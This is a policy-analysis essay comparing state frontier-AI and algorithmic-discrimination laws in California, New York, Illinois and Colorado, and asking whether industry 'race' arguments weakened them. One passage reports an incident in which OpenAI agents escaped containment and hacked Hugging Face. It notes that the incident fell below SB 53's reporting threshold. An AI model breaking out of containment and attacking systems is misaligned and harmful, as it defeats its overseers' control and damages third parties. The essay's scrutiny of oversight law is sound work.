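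Parts of Newsom's veto message resemble the race argument. He opened by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he warned against "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement". But he did not mention China, another state or a company that might leave. He used the word "race" once, saying that adaptability matters "as we race to regulate a technology still in its infancy".

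Newsom openly rejected the opponents' case on one point. OpenAI's main argument was that Washington should handle AI's national-security risks. In his veto message, Newsom disagreed with those who denied California a role there and wrote that "a California-only approach may well be warranted". He was probably sincere, because this was an awkward thing to say in a message that gave OpenAI the outcome it wanted.

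Newsom didn't mention the threat of departures, but that doesn't prove it had no influence. Still, protecting the state's industry is a respectable reason for a veto, and he could have given it with little political harm if he had found it decisive. The California Chamber of Commerce did give it, saying in a statement thanking him that the bill would have put "California's place as the global hub of innovation at tremendous risk" (CalChamber, 2024).

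### The expert group

The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reports that on the day of the veto, Newsom also announced that leading experts would help the state find a better approach. The group's leaders were Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank.

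The Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models (2025) published its final report on June 17, 2025. It recommended a "trust but verify" approach, under which developers manage their own risks but must disclose enough for others to check. According to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025), the group wanted evidence-based legislation that balanced safety and innovation.

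The group treated California's lead in AI as an advantage to use. MLex's *California working group releases report on frontier AI policy* (2025) quotes a passage describing the state as "the epicenter of global AI innovation" with "a unique opportunity" to support frontier AI while dealing with its risks. This is milder than the race argument, because a state can worry that a rule will slow innovation without believing that rivals will gain or that companies will leave.

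Within weeks, Wiener turned the recommendations into a bill. On July 9 he amended SB 53, until then a narrower measure, to require public disclosures from the largest AI companies, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. His office presented this as turning voluntary commitments into "a level playing field", so competition between companies had become an argument for the law. The Senate approved the final version by 29 votes to 8 on September 13, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

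### The two texts compared

The table sets SB 1047 as passed beside the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) as signed.

| Subject | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing power | Over 10^26 operations, whatever the cost |
| Who has the main duties | Every developer of a covered model | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
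| Testing | Developers must test for critical harm before release and keep records that let others repeat the tests | Developers must publish how they assess catastrophic risk, with a summary of the results |
| Dangerous models | No release if an unreasonable risk remains | No equivalent |
| Shutdown | Developers need a full shutdown capability before training starts | No equivalent |
| Audits | An independent audit every year from 2026 | No audit duty, but developers must describe how they use outside assessors |
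| Safety plan | Developers publish it, with redactions | Developers publish it, with redactions |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, plus contractors and unpaid advisers who work on risk | Employees whose job is to handle critical safety risks |
| Penalties | Up to 10 percent of the cost of training compute, then 30 percent, for violations that cause harm or imminent danger | Up to $1 million per violation |
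| Damages | The attorney general can seek them | No equivalent |

The biggest change is who sets the standard. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care, and a court could have decided that their precautions fell short. SB 53 instead requires a developer to write its own framework and follow it, so the state can punish a company for breaking its own rules but not for writing weak ones. Developers with less than $500 million in revenue don't need a framework, but they must still publish basic facts about new models and report incidents.

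SB 1047 would have tied its largest penalties to the cost of the computing power used to train a model. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, the maximum would have been $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for later ones. SB 53 allows up to $1 million, regardless of the model's cost. But a developer can be penalized under SB 53 for a missing document, whereas SB 1047 reserved its cost-based penalties for violations that hurt someone, damaged or stole property, or threatened public safety.

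Whistleblower protections also became narrower. SB 53's special protections don't cover an engineer who trains a model and notices a danger but has no safety role. That engineer has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, attributes the restriction to late amendments.

SB 53 is stricter in a few places. Large developers must send the state regular summaries, by default every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risks from models they use internally, whether or not they later release them. The law sets no minimum cost for a covered model, and it counts later rounds of training towards the threshold of 10^26 operations. A developer can meet the incident-reporting duty by following federal rules that the state has accepted as equivalent.

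### Did the race argument remove the strongest duties?

There is a decent case that the race framing changed which rules California adopted. The clauses that burdened developers most (shutdown, audits, the bar on release, damages) were dropped after a month of warnings that developers would leave. Newsom said he vetoed the first bill mainly because it covered only the largest models, but he then signed one with the same 10^26 threshold, whose main duties probably fall on even fewer companies. Legislators answered his objection only with a finding that smaller developers might need further legislation. If scope wasn't the real problem, industry opposition is the obvious alternative explanation for the veto.

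Objections to the vetoed bill's design also explain much of the difference between the two measures. Newsom asked for rules based on evidence, and SB 53 is largely a system for collecting evidence. Open-source developers had complained about shutdown requirements and about liability for what others do with their models, and SB 53 contains neither. Lofgren's letter supported the whistleblower clauses and CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster, and both survived in some form. The Markup reported in *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) that the large companies had said little about the whistleblower clauses.

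A third possibility is that developers simply disliked the cost. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that SB 53 lost strength after lobbying by the tech industry. This looks like the trimming that the earlier calculation predicts, but companies with nowhere else to go would have lobbied for the same cuts, and a government would have made much the same ones to placate them.

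The letters are not enough to separate these causes, because the same people made all the arguments at once. The race argument probably made SB 1047 harder to sign by reminding the governor how much of the industry he had to lose, but there is little evidence that it determined which clauses were dropped. The best-documented changes, made in August 2024, responded to complaints about the bill's design.

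This was also not a race to the bottom in the strict sense, because no other state had a frontier law in 2024 and so California had no laxer law to match. California later passed SB 53, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* calls the first frontier AI law, and New York and Illinois have since passed similar ones. SB 53 is much weaker than SB 1047 but much stricter than having no frontier law, as was the case in California before.

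### The first year under SB 53

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. In the summary of *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) mention no developer that left California or withheld a model because of the law. This is weak evidence that none did, since the report is about implementation, not relocation. The report is also a friendly assessment, because Cuéllar, who co-led the governor's expert group, co-wrote it.

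There are fairly strong reasons, though, to expect few departures. SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the models it trains, without mentioning location, so moving to another state wouldn't obviously exempt a developer. Compliance also costs little for the companies that made the loudest predictions. The legislature noted in the law's findings that major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, and a developer can make the required disclosures in the technical document it normally releases with a new model.

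How well companies comply is harder to judge. Anyone can read the frameworks, but incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the state's first anonymised summary is not due until 2027. Ziosi and colleagues say California still needs to build its capacity to evaluate models and make sure it hears enough about serious incidents.

The definitions have already mattered in one incident, when OpenAI agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts open-source models and had signed one of the letters about SB 1047. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that, according to the state, the incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone or meets another part of the definition, such as a model deceiving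 its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours whenever a covered model acted in a way that no user had requested and demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. The hack would have been much more likely to meet that test. Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have signed the original bill.

In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Two years earlier, the company had predicted that a state safety law would drive engineers away. OpenAI had a reputational reason to make the request, since its own agents had hacked another company that year, and asking for more safeguards doesn't commit it to supporting any particular clause of SB 1047. But the request is hard to reconcile with a belief that strict state rules drive the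 industry away.

On September 18, 2026, Newsom also ordered state agencies to recommend policies on mandatory independent verification, wider incident reporting and kill switches (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). Moses also lists two audit laws. One creates a voluntary scheme for state-approved auditors and the other will require AI auditors to register from 2029, but neither requires developers to undergo an audit. The order doesn't bind developers either, but it puts shutdown and outside checks back under discussion two years after the veto. The hacks seem to have raised S in the earlier calculation, the value the state places on having the rule.

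## How New York and Illinois copied California's law and changed it

New York and Illinois have adopted frontier AI laws that take most of their wording from SB 53, a 2025 California law that requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul used the California text to replace a stricter bill that the legislature had already passed. Illinois lawmakers started from the same text and made it stricter. The spread of SB 53 looks partly like a California effect, but New York's weakening of its bill looks at first more like a race to the bottom.

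### New York's bill before and after the rewrite

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. Parts of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) resemble SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed. The act covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing power to train. Developers had to keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and they could not release a model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The act defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, from certain weapons or from crimes the model committed on its own.

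The bill had already lost some clauses by then. Its first print listed a section on employee protections, and *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the initial version also required outside audits. The version that passed in June only required developers to review their own plans once a year, so the audit requirement was gone before the later talks with Hochul, which some accounts blame for its loss.

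A New York governor can sign a bill on the condition that legislators amend it in the new year. Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* explains that the bill would have died at the end of December without Governor Hochul's signature. That gave the sponsors, State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, little room to refuse her changes. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that she first proposed a near-verbatim copy of SB 53, and that after an apparent stalemate the two sides agreed on that text with some additions. She signed on December 19, 2025. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed the June text and replaced it with the new one.

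The table sets both versions beside the Illinois law, SB 315.

| Subject | RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | RAISE Act as amended in 2026 | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that spent over $100 million on computing power for frontier models | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | No equivalent | No equivalent |
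| Incidents to report | Critical harm, and listed events that demonstrably raise the risk of it | Mainly events that kill or injure someone or cause a catastrophe | Mainly events that kill or injure someone or cause a catastrophe |
| Reporting deadline | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
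| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Start | 90 days after becoming law | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, with safety plans and audits from 2028 |

The sponsors did win some concessions. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has happened, compared with 15 days under SB 53. Safety plans must describe "in detail" how a developer handles each risk. A new state office, funded by fees on developers, can write further rules.

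The narrower definition of an incident makes the short deadline much less useful. The June text counted a model acting without a user's request as an incident if this demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. The amended law copies SB 53's definition, which was too narrow to cover the OpenAI agents' hack of Hugging Face, so New York's law would probably not cover a similar incident either.

The change to a revenue threshold also fits poorly with opponents' argument that the bill would help China, because it freed lower-revenue Chinese developers from the bill's main duties. Route Fifty notes that the June version would have covered heavily funded start-ups with little revenue, and companies in countries such as China, where revenues are generally lower. That version also covered some models made by distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one's output. CSIS thinks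 legislators probably added that clause because of the Chinese company DeepSeek.

### Why Hochul wanted California's text

Hochul gave two reasons. In her signing memo, she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). In a public statement, she said the law would create "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states" (quoted in Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*, 2025).

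Hochul's wish for a benchmark explains the cuts to the fines better than the complaint about specificity does. California had set the benchmark low, whereas a cap of $10 million is just as specific as a cap of $1 million. Hochul reportedly wanted a flat $1 million even for repeat violations, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The complaint about specificity still has some merit, because the June bill relied on words like "reasonable" and "appropriate" without defining them.

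There is good evidence of industry pressure. The bill's sponsors accused technology lobbyists and venture capitalists of spending millions to kill or weaken it (New York State Senate, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, 2025). The sponsors had an interest in making their win look hard, but Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* (May 2026) also reports "substantial input from OpenAI lobbyists" before California and New York passed their laws. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a safety group that has clashed with OpenAI, told Politico that the company weakened New York's bill largely by pressing Hochul to align it with California's. In *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, a Carnegie Endowment commentary, Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026) think Hochul probably chose SB 53 because it seemed less exposed to an industry backlash.

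Opponents also used the race argument. Leading the Future, a political fund partly financed by OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, said the June bill was the kind of law that would "open the door for China to win the global race for AI leadership". Andrews quotes the statement, which CNBC reported in November 2025 as the fund prepared to campaign against Bores's run for Congress. Hochul had not yet signed the bill, so the argument could have influenced her, but she doesn't mention China or departing companies in her memo or statement.

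Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, gave the most direct evidence that Hochul worried about losing business. He told Politico that she and Newsom were particularly sensitive to the danger that an overly strict law would reduce their states' earnings from AI. Lehane may have exaggerated, since lobbyists like to look effective, and Newsom's spokesperson denied that any one stakeholder had shaped the governor's decisions. Hochul's office did not comment. But OpenAI had lobbied both governors, so Lehane had some basis for his account, and it fits what Hochul did. Fear of losing AI business probably contributed to the cuts, along with the simpler wish to avoid a fight with a rich industry.

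Federal pressure is another explanation. Eight days before Hochul signed, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws, complaining of 50 conflicting sets of rules. A law that matched California's was easier to defend against that complaint.

### Illinois and the outside audit

Broadband Breakfast's *Illinois Clears Landmark AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that Illinois legislators announced SB 315 in May 2026 and passed it within weeks, by 110 votes to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6. The law's thresholds and definition of catastrophic risk match those in California and New York, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Illinois took the short reporting deadline and the higher fines for repeat violations from New York. Like California, it protects employees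 who handle critical safety risks from retaliation.

The Illinois law's main addition is the annual audit. From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor with expertise in the safety of frontier models. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, though the developer may forbid copying or require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, add that the audit report must state whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and explain each deviation. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy.

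Illinois lawmakers were the first to enact an outside-evaluator requirement. New York's sponsors had lost a similar clause, and CSIS reports that the one Wiener added to SB 53 in July 2025 was gone by the final text.

The audit checks whether a company has followed its own safety plan, so a developer that promises little can pass easily. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, an advocacy group that helped shape the bill, said a company could keep all its promises, pass the audit and still have a risky product (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) gives the example of a plan that says only that the company "may also solicit external expert input", which no auditor could meaningfully check.

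OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. TechNet, an association of technology executives, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress also opposed it, arguing that certified auditors and agreed methods did not yet exist. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights replies that the 2028 start leaves time to develop them, and that auditors can check a company against its own plan without agreeing on what makes a model safe. The reply is convincing on timing but weaker on the supply of auditors, because Latham & Watkins expect the rules on expertise and independence to narrow the pool significantly at first.

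Neither Dougherty's report nor the NYU article records an opponent who predicted that companies would leave Illinois or that China would gain. None of the leading frontier developers has its headquarters there, so a threat to leave would have carried less weight than in California. In New York, opponents made the race argument and the bill ended up narrower. As far as these accounts show, opponents in Illinois didn't make it, and the audit survived. This suggests the argument may have influenced the outcome, but Illinois also had two leading developers on its side, and it legislated a month after Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could find software flaws on its own. Representative Daniel Didech, the House sponsor, alluded to Mythos when he explained why the risks were real.

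### Did the companies ask for matching laws?

In May 2026 Lehane described to Politico a strategy that closely resembles Vogel's California effect. OpenAI wanted big states to "mirror each other to de facto create a national standard", a plan the company calls reverse federalism. *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (Schweikert, 2026) also reports that Illinois lawmakers sought a de facto national standard "at the urging of industry lobbyists". Anthropic told WIRED that SB 315 would help establish "a baseline that every leading AI developer is expected to meet" (*Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill*).

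The New York case fits the theory less well than the Illinois one. Hochul proposed SB 53's text before the law took effect in January 2026, so no company had yet had to comply with it. Matching California also meant weakening the bill on her desk. In Vogel's account, carmakers lobbied for the stricter of two standards, but aligning New York with California gave OpenAI the weaker one. Bores said the final deal had proved that "SB 53 is not the ceiling", which suggests that some in the industry had been presenting it as one.

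OpenAI's motive also differs from the carmakers'. The carmakers wanted to burden domestic rivals, but SB 53 already applies to developers wherever they have their offices, so a copy in Illinois covers few rivals that California's law misses. OpenAI had more to gain from preparing only one set of documents and having a ready template for Congress. Lehane also argued that government involvement gives the public confidence in the technology.

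The content of the model law also mattered to OpenAI. Politico judged that these laws would give the company a stable legal framework with little new liability. Lehane compared the plan to the industry's campaign for near-identical state privacy laws. Privacy advocates widely saw those laws as giveaways because they stopped people from suing. In April 2026, OpenAI also backed a bill in Illinois limiting developers' liability for catastrophic harm, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*. That was its first choice in the state, and it endorsed SB 315 a month later.

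Anthropic published proposed transparency rules for legislators in 2025, and CSIS finds that the state laws share their core elements. A company gains from a law that resembles its existing practice, because complying costs it little and its competitors must do the same. The Chamber of Progress, whose partners include Google, Apple and Amazon, represents many companies that had made no such proposal. It objected mainly to the audit, an expense that complying with California's law had not prepared companies for.

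OpenAI and Anthropic would also have to pay for audits, so a desire for uniform laws can't explain their support for this clause. Calvin, a critic of OpenAI, had expected the company to ask Illinois to copy the other two laws, without audits. He thought the endorsement might be a deliberate reset after earlier tactics had failed. Large companies can also absorb such costs more easily, as Darren Kimura, head of a company that sells AI control systems, told Fortune (2026) about the stricter rules OpenAI proposed in California in August. This may benefit OpenAI without being its motive. SB 315 requires audits only for companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so it spares the small competitors who would struggle most.

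OpenAI soon loosened its idea of uniformity. In July 2026, Lehane warned in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that without discipline states would produce "policy creep". By September, he was arguing in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that "harmonization does not mean freezing requirements in place" and backing further California bills, including some that OpenAI had earlier declined to endorse. He attributed the change to a jump in what models could do.

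### Other states

*Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session* (Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) calls the spread of SB 53 a "Sacramento effect" and finds frontier bills in six more states, including Illinois, which had not yet enacted its law. None of the other five had enacted one when Pritzker signed SB 315, which made Illinois only the third state with a frontier law.

- Massachusetts S. 2630 reproduces the text that California and New York adopted. Legislators were still considering it in September 2026, when OpenAI said it supported independent audits in the state's frontier legislation.
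- Michigan HB 4668 is closer to New York's June 2025 bill. It looks at spending on computing power and adds an outside audit, but it leaves developers to decide whether and how to report incidents. In mid-2026 CSIS described it as not close to final approval.
- Utah HB 286, Nebraska LB 1083 and Tennessee HB 1898 added duties on child safety, such as publishing a plan to protect children. All three legislatures finish their regular sessions in the spring, so these bills had evidently failed for the year.

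The developers covered by California's law sell in all of these states, so the firms in Vogel's account had much the same reason to want copies everywhere. Yet the three states that have enacted frontier laws all have Democratic governors and legislatures, and Lehane described them to Politico as "deep blue states" that were going to regulate in some form anyway. A state's own politics seems to determine whether it legislates at all. California's text, and the companies' preference for it, then influence what the law contains.

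CSIS offers a different explanation for the similarity, which it calls coevolution. The threshold of 10^26 operations came from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and many of the same experts, campaign groups and companies worked on the state bills and on Europe's code of practice for general-purpose models. State lawmakers also coordinated with one another. Coevolution explains why most frontier rules include safety plans and risk assessments, but it can't explain why the RAISE Act repeats most of SB 53's legislative findings. Those match because Hochul proposed California's text.

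Illinois may now be influencing California in turn. Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors on September 9, 2026, two months after Illinois acted. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that the laws would create a California-specific regime and add to fragmentation, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Illinois is still stricter on audits because it requires them and California does not.

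### Should one state set the national rules?

Critics of California's influence object on grounds of cost and democracy. *No Single State Should Dictate National AI Policy*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that the California effect "has come for AI" and that companies will follow the most restrictive large state's rules wherever they operate. It quotes Trump's warning that without a federal standard "the most restrictive state will be the one that rules". In Reason's *California's Tech Regulations Could Strangle AI Innovation for the Whole Country*, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute accepts that states can experiment but argues that a state's policy is "no longer an experiment" once its effects spill over into other states.

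Both articles tie this to China. Adam Thierer of R Street told Reason that the outlook was grim for people who feared that America was slipping behind, and R Street wanted Congress to act so that the country could stay ahead as the race intensified. OpenAI had also used the race to argue for uniformity when it asked Newsom in August 2025 to harmonise state rules with federal and global ones. It asked readers to imagine the Space Race under state-by-state regulations and, according to PYMNTS, claimed that Chinese companies would "benefit from regulations that burden their US competitors with inconsistent standards". In this version of the race argument, the problem is differences between states, so a state can address it by copying a neighbour's law, even a fairly strict one.

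So far, the evidence is mostly against the complaint that frontier laws cost too much to comply with. Phillips-Robins and Singer conclude that developers do not yet face the substantial extra burden that supporters of preemption predicted. Latham & Watkins tell clients that companies ready for the California and New York laws will need no significant new spending for Illinois until 2028, and only modest adjustments to existing programmes. The firm sells compliance advice, so it has little reason to understate the work. R Street illustrates the complaint with a start-up that has about $55,000 a month and must pay $6,000 in legal fees to change a privacy policy, but such companies are far too small for these laws to cover.

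Copying also weakens developers' threats to leave. A developer that pulled out of New York would still have to produce nearly the same documents for California, so the chance that a copied clause drives business away (p in the earlier calculation) is close to zero. Only the clauses that New York and Illinois added could drive developers away, and those additions are small. If a large developer had failed to report an incident before and then failed to report one that all three laws cover, the maximum penalties would total $7 million ($1 million in California and $3 million in each of the other states). That is 1.4 percent of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold, and far less for the leading developers.

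Low costs don't answer the complaint that the rules are undemocratic. Thierer, in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, argues that states can't serve as laboratories when one or two large ones effectively impose their standard on the country. This objection is strongest where companies apply California's rules nationwide, since a voter in Tennessee has no say in them. It is weaker in Illinois, whose own legislature adopted the rules almost unanimously. New York's legislators also voted for a frontier law, but the one they chose in June 2025 was much stricter than the one Hochul gave them.

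## Colorado's AI law, replaced before it took effect

While California's frontier law was spreading to New York and Illinois, Colorado was retreating from a different kind of AI law. Its legislature passed the country's first broad law on high-risk AI in May 2024, postponed it in 2025, and replaced it with a narrower one in May 2026, before any company had to comply. The governor and business groups warned throughout that Colorado would lose jobs and investment under the original law. But xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued the state five weeks before the replacement became law, so the race argument may not have been the only cause of the change.

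### Signed with reservations

The first law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), covered AI systems that play a substantial part in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, health care and similar matters. It required developers, who build or substantially modify the systems, and deployers, who use them, to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, including cases where a system unintentionally puts a protected group at an unlawful disadvantage.

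Colorado was supposed to act alongside Connecticut. The Sum & Substance's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* (2024) reports that the sponsor, Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, had written an identical bill with a Connecticut senator, James Maroney. Just before Colorado's final votes, Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, announced that he would veto his state's version. Colorado Governor Jared Polis's administration wanted Rodriguez to settle for a task force, but he pressed on. The legislature passed the bill despite the prospect that Colorado would be the only state with such a law, by 41 votes to 22 in the House and 28 to 7 in the Senate.

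Business groups objected to the bill for several reasons that month. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked for a veto on May 7 because the bill could "stifle positive future innovation", an objection that would still apply if every state had the same law. TechNet, the technology association that later opposed the Illinois audit, feared that Colorado would become an island of regulation. On May 24, after the signing, AFSA's *SB24-205, Industry Concerns* (2024), a joint letter from trade groups, predicted that the law would harm Colorado businesses, AI start-ups and the state's future growth.

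Polis, a Democrat who had founded internet companies before entering politics, signed the bill on May 17 and attached a letter describing his concerns. He worried about its effect on an industry "fueling critical technological advancements across our state" and disliked its "complex compliance regime". He also wrote that a patchwork of state rules could deter competition and that the federal government was better placed to handle the problem. *Gov. Jared Polis loves AI to death* (Caldara, 2025) quoted that passage approvingly a year later. Polis later supported a ten-year federal ban on state AI rules, which would have blocked Colorado's own law.

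The race argument appears most clearly in an open letter of June 13, 2024, in which Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez (2024) promised to revise the law before it took effect. Phil Weiser was the attorney general, who would enforce the law, and Rodriguez had just fought to pass it. The three said Colorado companies had warned them of job losses and trouble raising capital. They wanted a definition of AI in line with those of "states with substantial technology sectors", and said they would consider ways to make Colorado "the most welcoming environment for technological innovation". They closed by telling the world that Colorado was "open for business".

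This is better evidence than the lobbying letters in California because its signers had power over the text and connected specific planned changes to the fear of losing business. Weiser signed it even though his office had testified that the bill might have too few guardrails.

### The delay, the lawsuit and the replacement

Attempts to rewrite the law failed in 2025, despite agreement to revise it. Amendments stalled in the regular session, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026). Polis called a special session in August. In a letter dated August 21, *Please Pause and Improve Colorado's AI Law (SB 24-205)* (2025), TechFreedom asked for a pause and said that Colorado should keep its "leadership in innovation". Every rewrite proposed in the special session failed, and days before it closed Rodriguez offered a delay instead, which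 moved the law's start date from February 1 to June 30, 2026.

Polis then convened a work group of industry representatives, consumer advocates, hospitals, school districts and technology companies to negotiate a new framework. During the group's work, President Trump singled out Colorado's law for criticism in a December 2025 executive order.

On April 9, 2026, xAI, which develops the Grok models, asked a federal court to block the law. According to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026), xAI claimed that the law compelled speech, regulated companies outside Colorado, was too vague, and denied people equal protection. The US Justice Department joined two weeks later on the equal protection claim, as Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026) explains. A court could have accepted these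 constitutional arguments without deciding whether the law drove companies away. xAI considered itself exposed to Colorado's law even though its headquarters were in Palo Alto, California.

Weiser, xAI and the Justice Department jointly asked the court to suspend the case's deadlines because the legislature might soon replace the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*. Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung agreed on April 27, before the law's June start date. His order barred the attorney general from starting enforcement over conduct that occurred up to 14 days after the court ruled on an injunction request from xAI. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that the order also covered any replacement passed that session.

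The replacement, SB 26-189, then moved quickly. It was introduced on May 1 and passed the Senate on May 7 and the House on May 9, according to FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Polis signed it on May 14.

### The two laws compared

The table sets the 2024 law beside the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026).

| Subject | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
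|---|---|---|
| Technology | AI systems that infer outputs from inputs | Any technology that uses personal data to compute outputs for decisions about people |
| Decisions | Eight areas, from jobs and loans to legal services | Seven areas, without legal services, and with exemptions for routine decisions, advertising and fraud prevention |
| Duty of care | Developers and deployers must take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | No equivalent, but existing anti-discrimination law applies |
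| Impact assessments | Deployers complete one every year and after major changes | No equivalent |
| Risk programmes | Deployers must maintain one | No equivalent |
| Reports to the attorney general | Within 90 days of discovering discrimination | No equivalent |
| Notice before a decision | Deployers tell the person directly, if they can, and describe the system | A prominent public notice or link is enough |
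| Notice after a bad outcome | The main reasons, and the type and source of the data | Within 30 days, a description of the decision and the technology's role, with more on request |
| Correcting data | Deployers must allow it | Deployers must allow it |
| Appeals and human review | An appeal, with human review if technically feasible | Human review and reconsideration, if commercially reasonable |
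| Liability | The attorney general can sue over a lack of reasonable care | In discrimination cases, courts divide fault between developer and deployer |
| Time to fix violations | A defence for firms that find and fix problems and follow a recognised risk framework | 60 days after a warning, until 2030 |
| Start | February 1, 2026, later June 30, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |

The 2024 law already exempted small deployers that met certain conditions from some of its duties, including the risk programme and the assessments. Only the attorney general can enforce either that law or its replacement.

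The most important loss is the duty to look for discrimination. Suppose a bank's software rejects too many older applicants. The first law would have required the bank to check for this every year and report it if found. The second gives each rejected applicant an explanation and the option to ask for a person to review the decision, but a single applicant can't see a pattern that shows up only across thousands of rejections. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, says the rewrite removed many important safety and testing requirements.

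Some parts of the law got stricter, but not enough to make up for the loss of the duty of care. Marmor, Serafino and Sisto (2026) point out in *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law* that the new definition covers software that doesn't use AI, so a program that only checks whether an answer falls in an acceptable range would qualify. Human reviewers must have training and the authority to overturn the decision, and they can't simply defer to the software. The law also voids contract clauses that make one company pay for another's discrimination.

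The exemptions suggest who had influence. Hospitals and other health-care bodies covered by federal privacy law are exempt from most of the new law, except when they hire people or decide who gets financial help. Schools and lenders can rely largely on notices that federal law already requires. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026) records that the state hospital association and an association of school executives both supported the bill at the Senate committee hearing on May 5. None of these institutions could plausibly threaten to move to Texas. They took part in the negotiations and wanted to avoid compliance costs, so domestic politics explains their exemptions better than the race argument does.

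### Did companies leave Colorado?

On February 17, 2026, Palantir, a data and AI company that was Colorado's most valuable public company, announced on X that it had moved its headquarters from Denver to Miami. It gave no reason and didn't answer questions from CBS News (*Palantir, controversial data company tied to ICE, CIA, multiple countries' militaries*, 2026).

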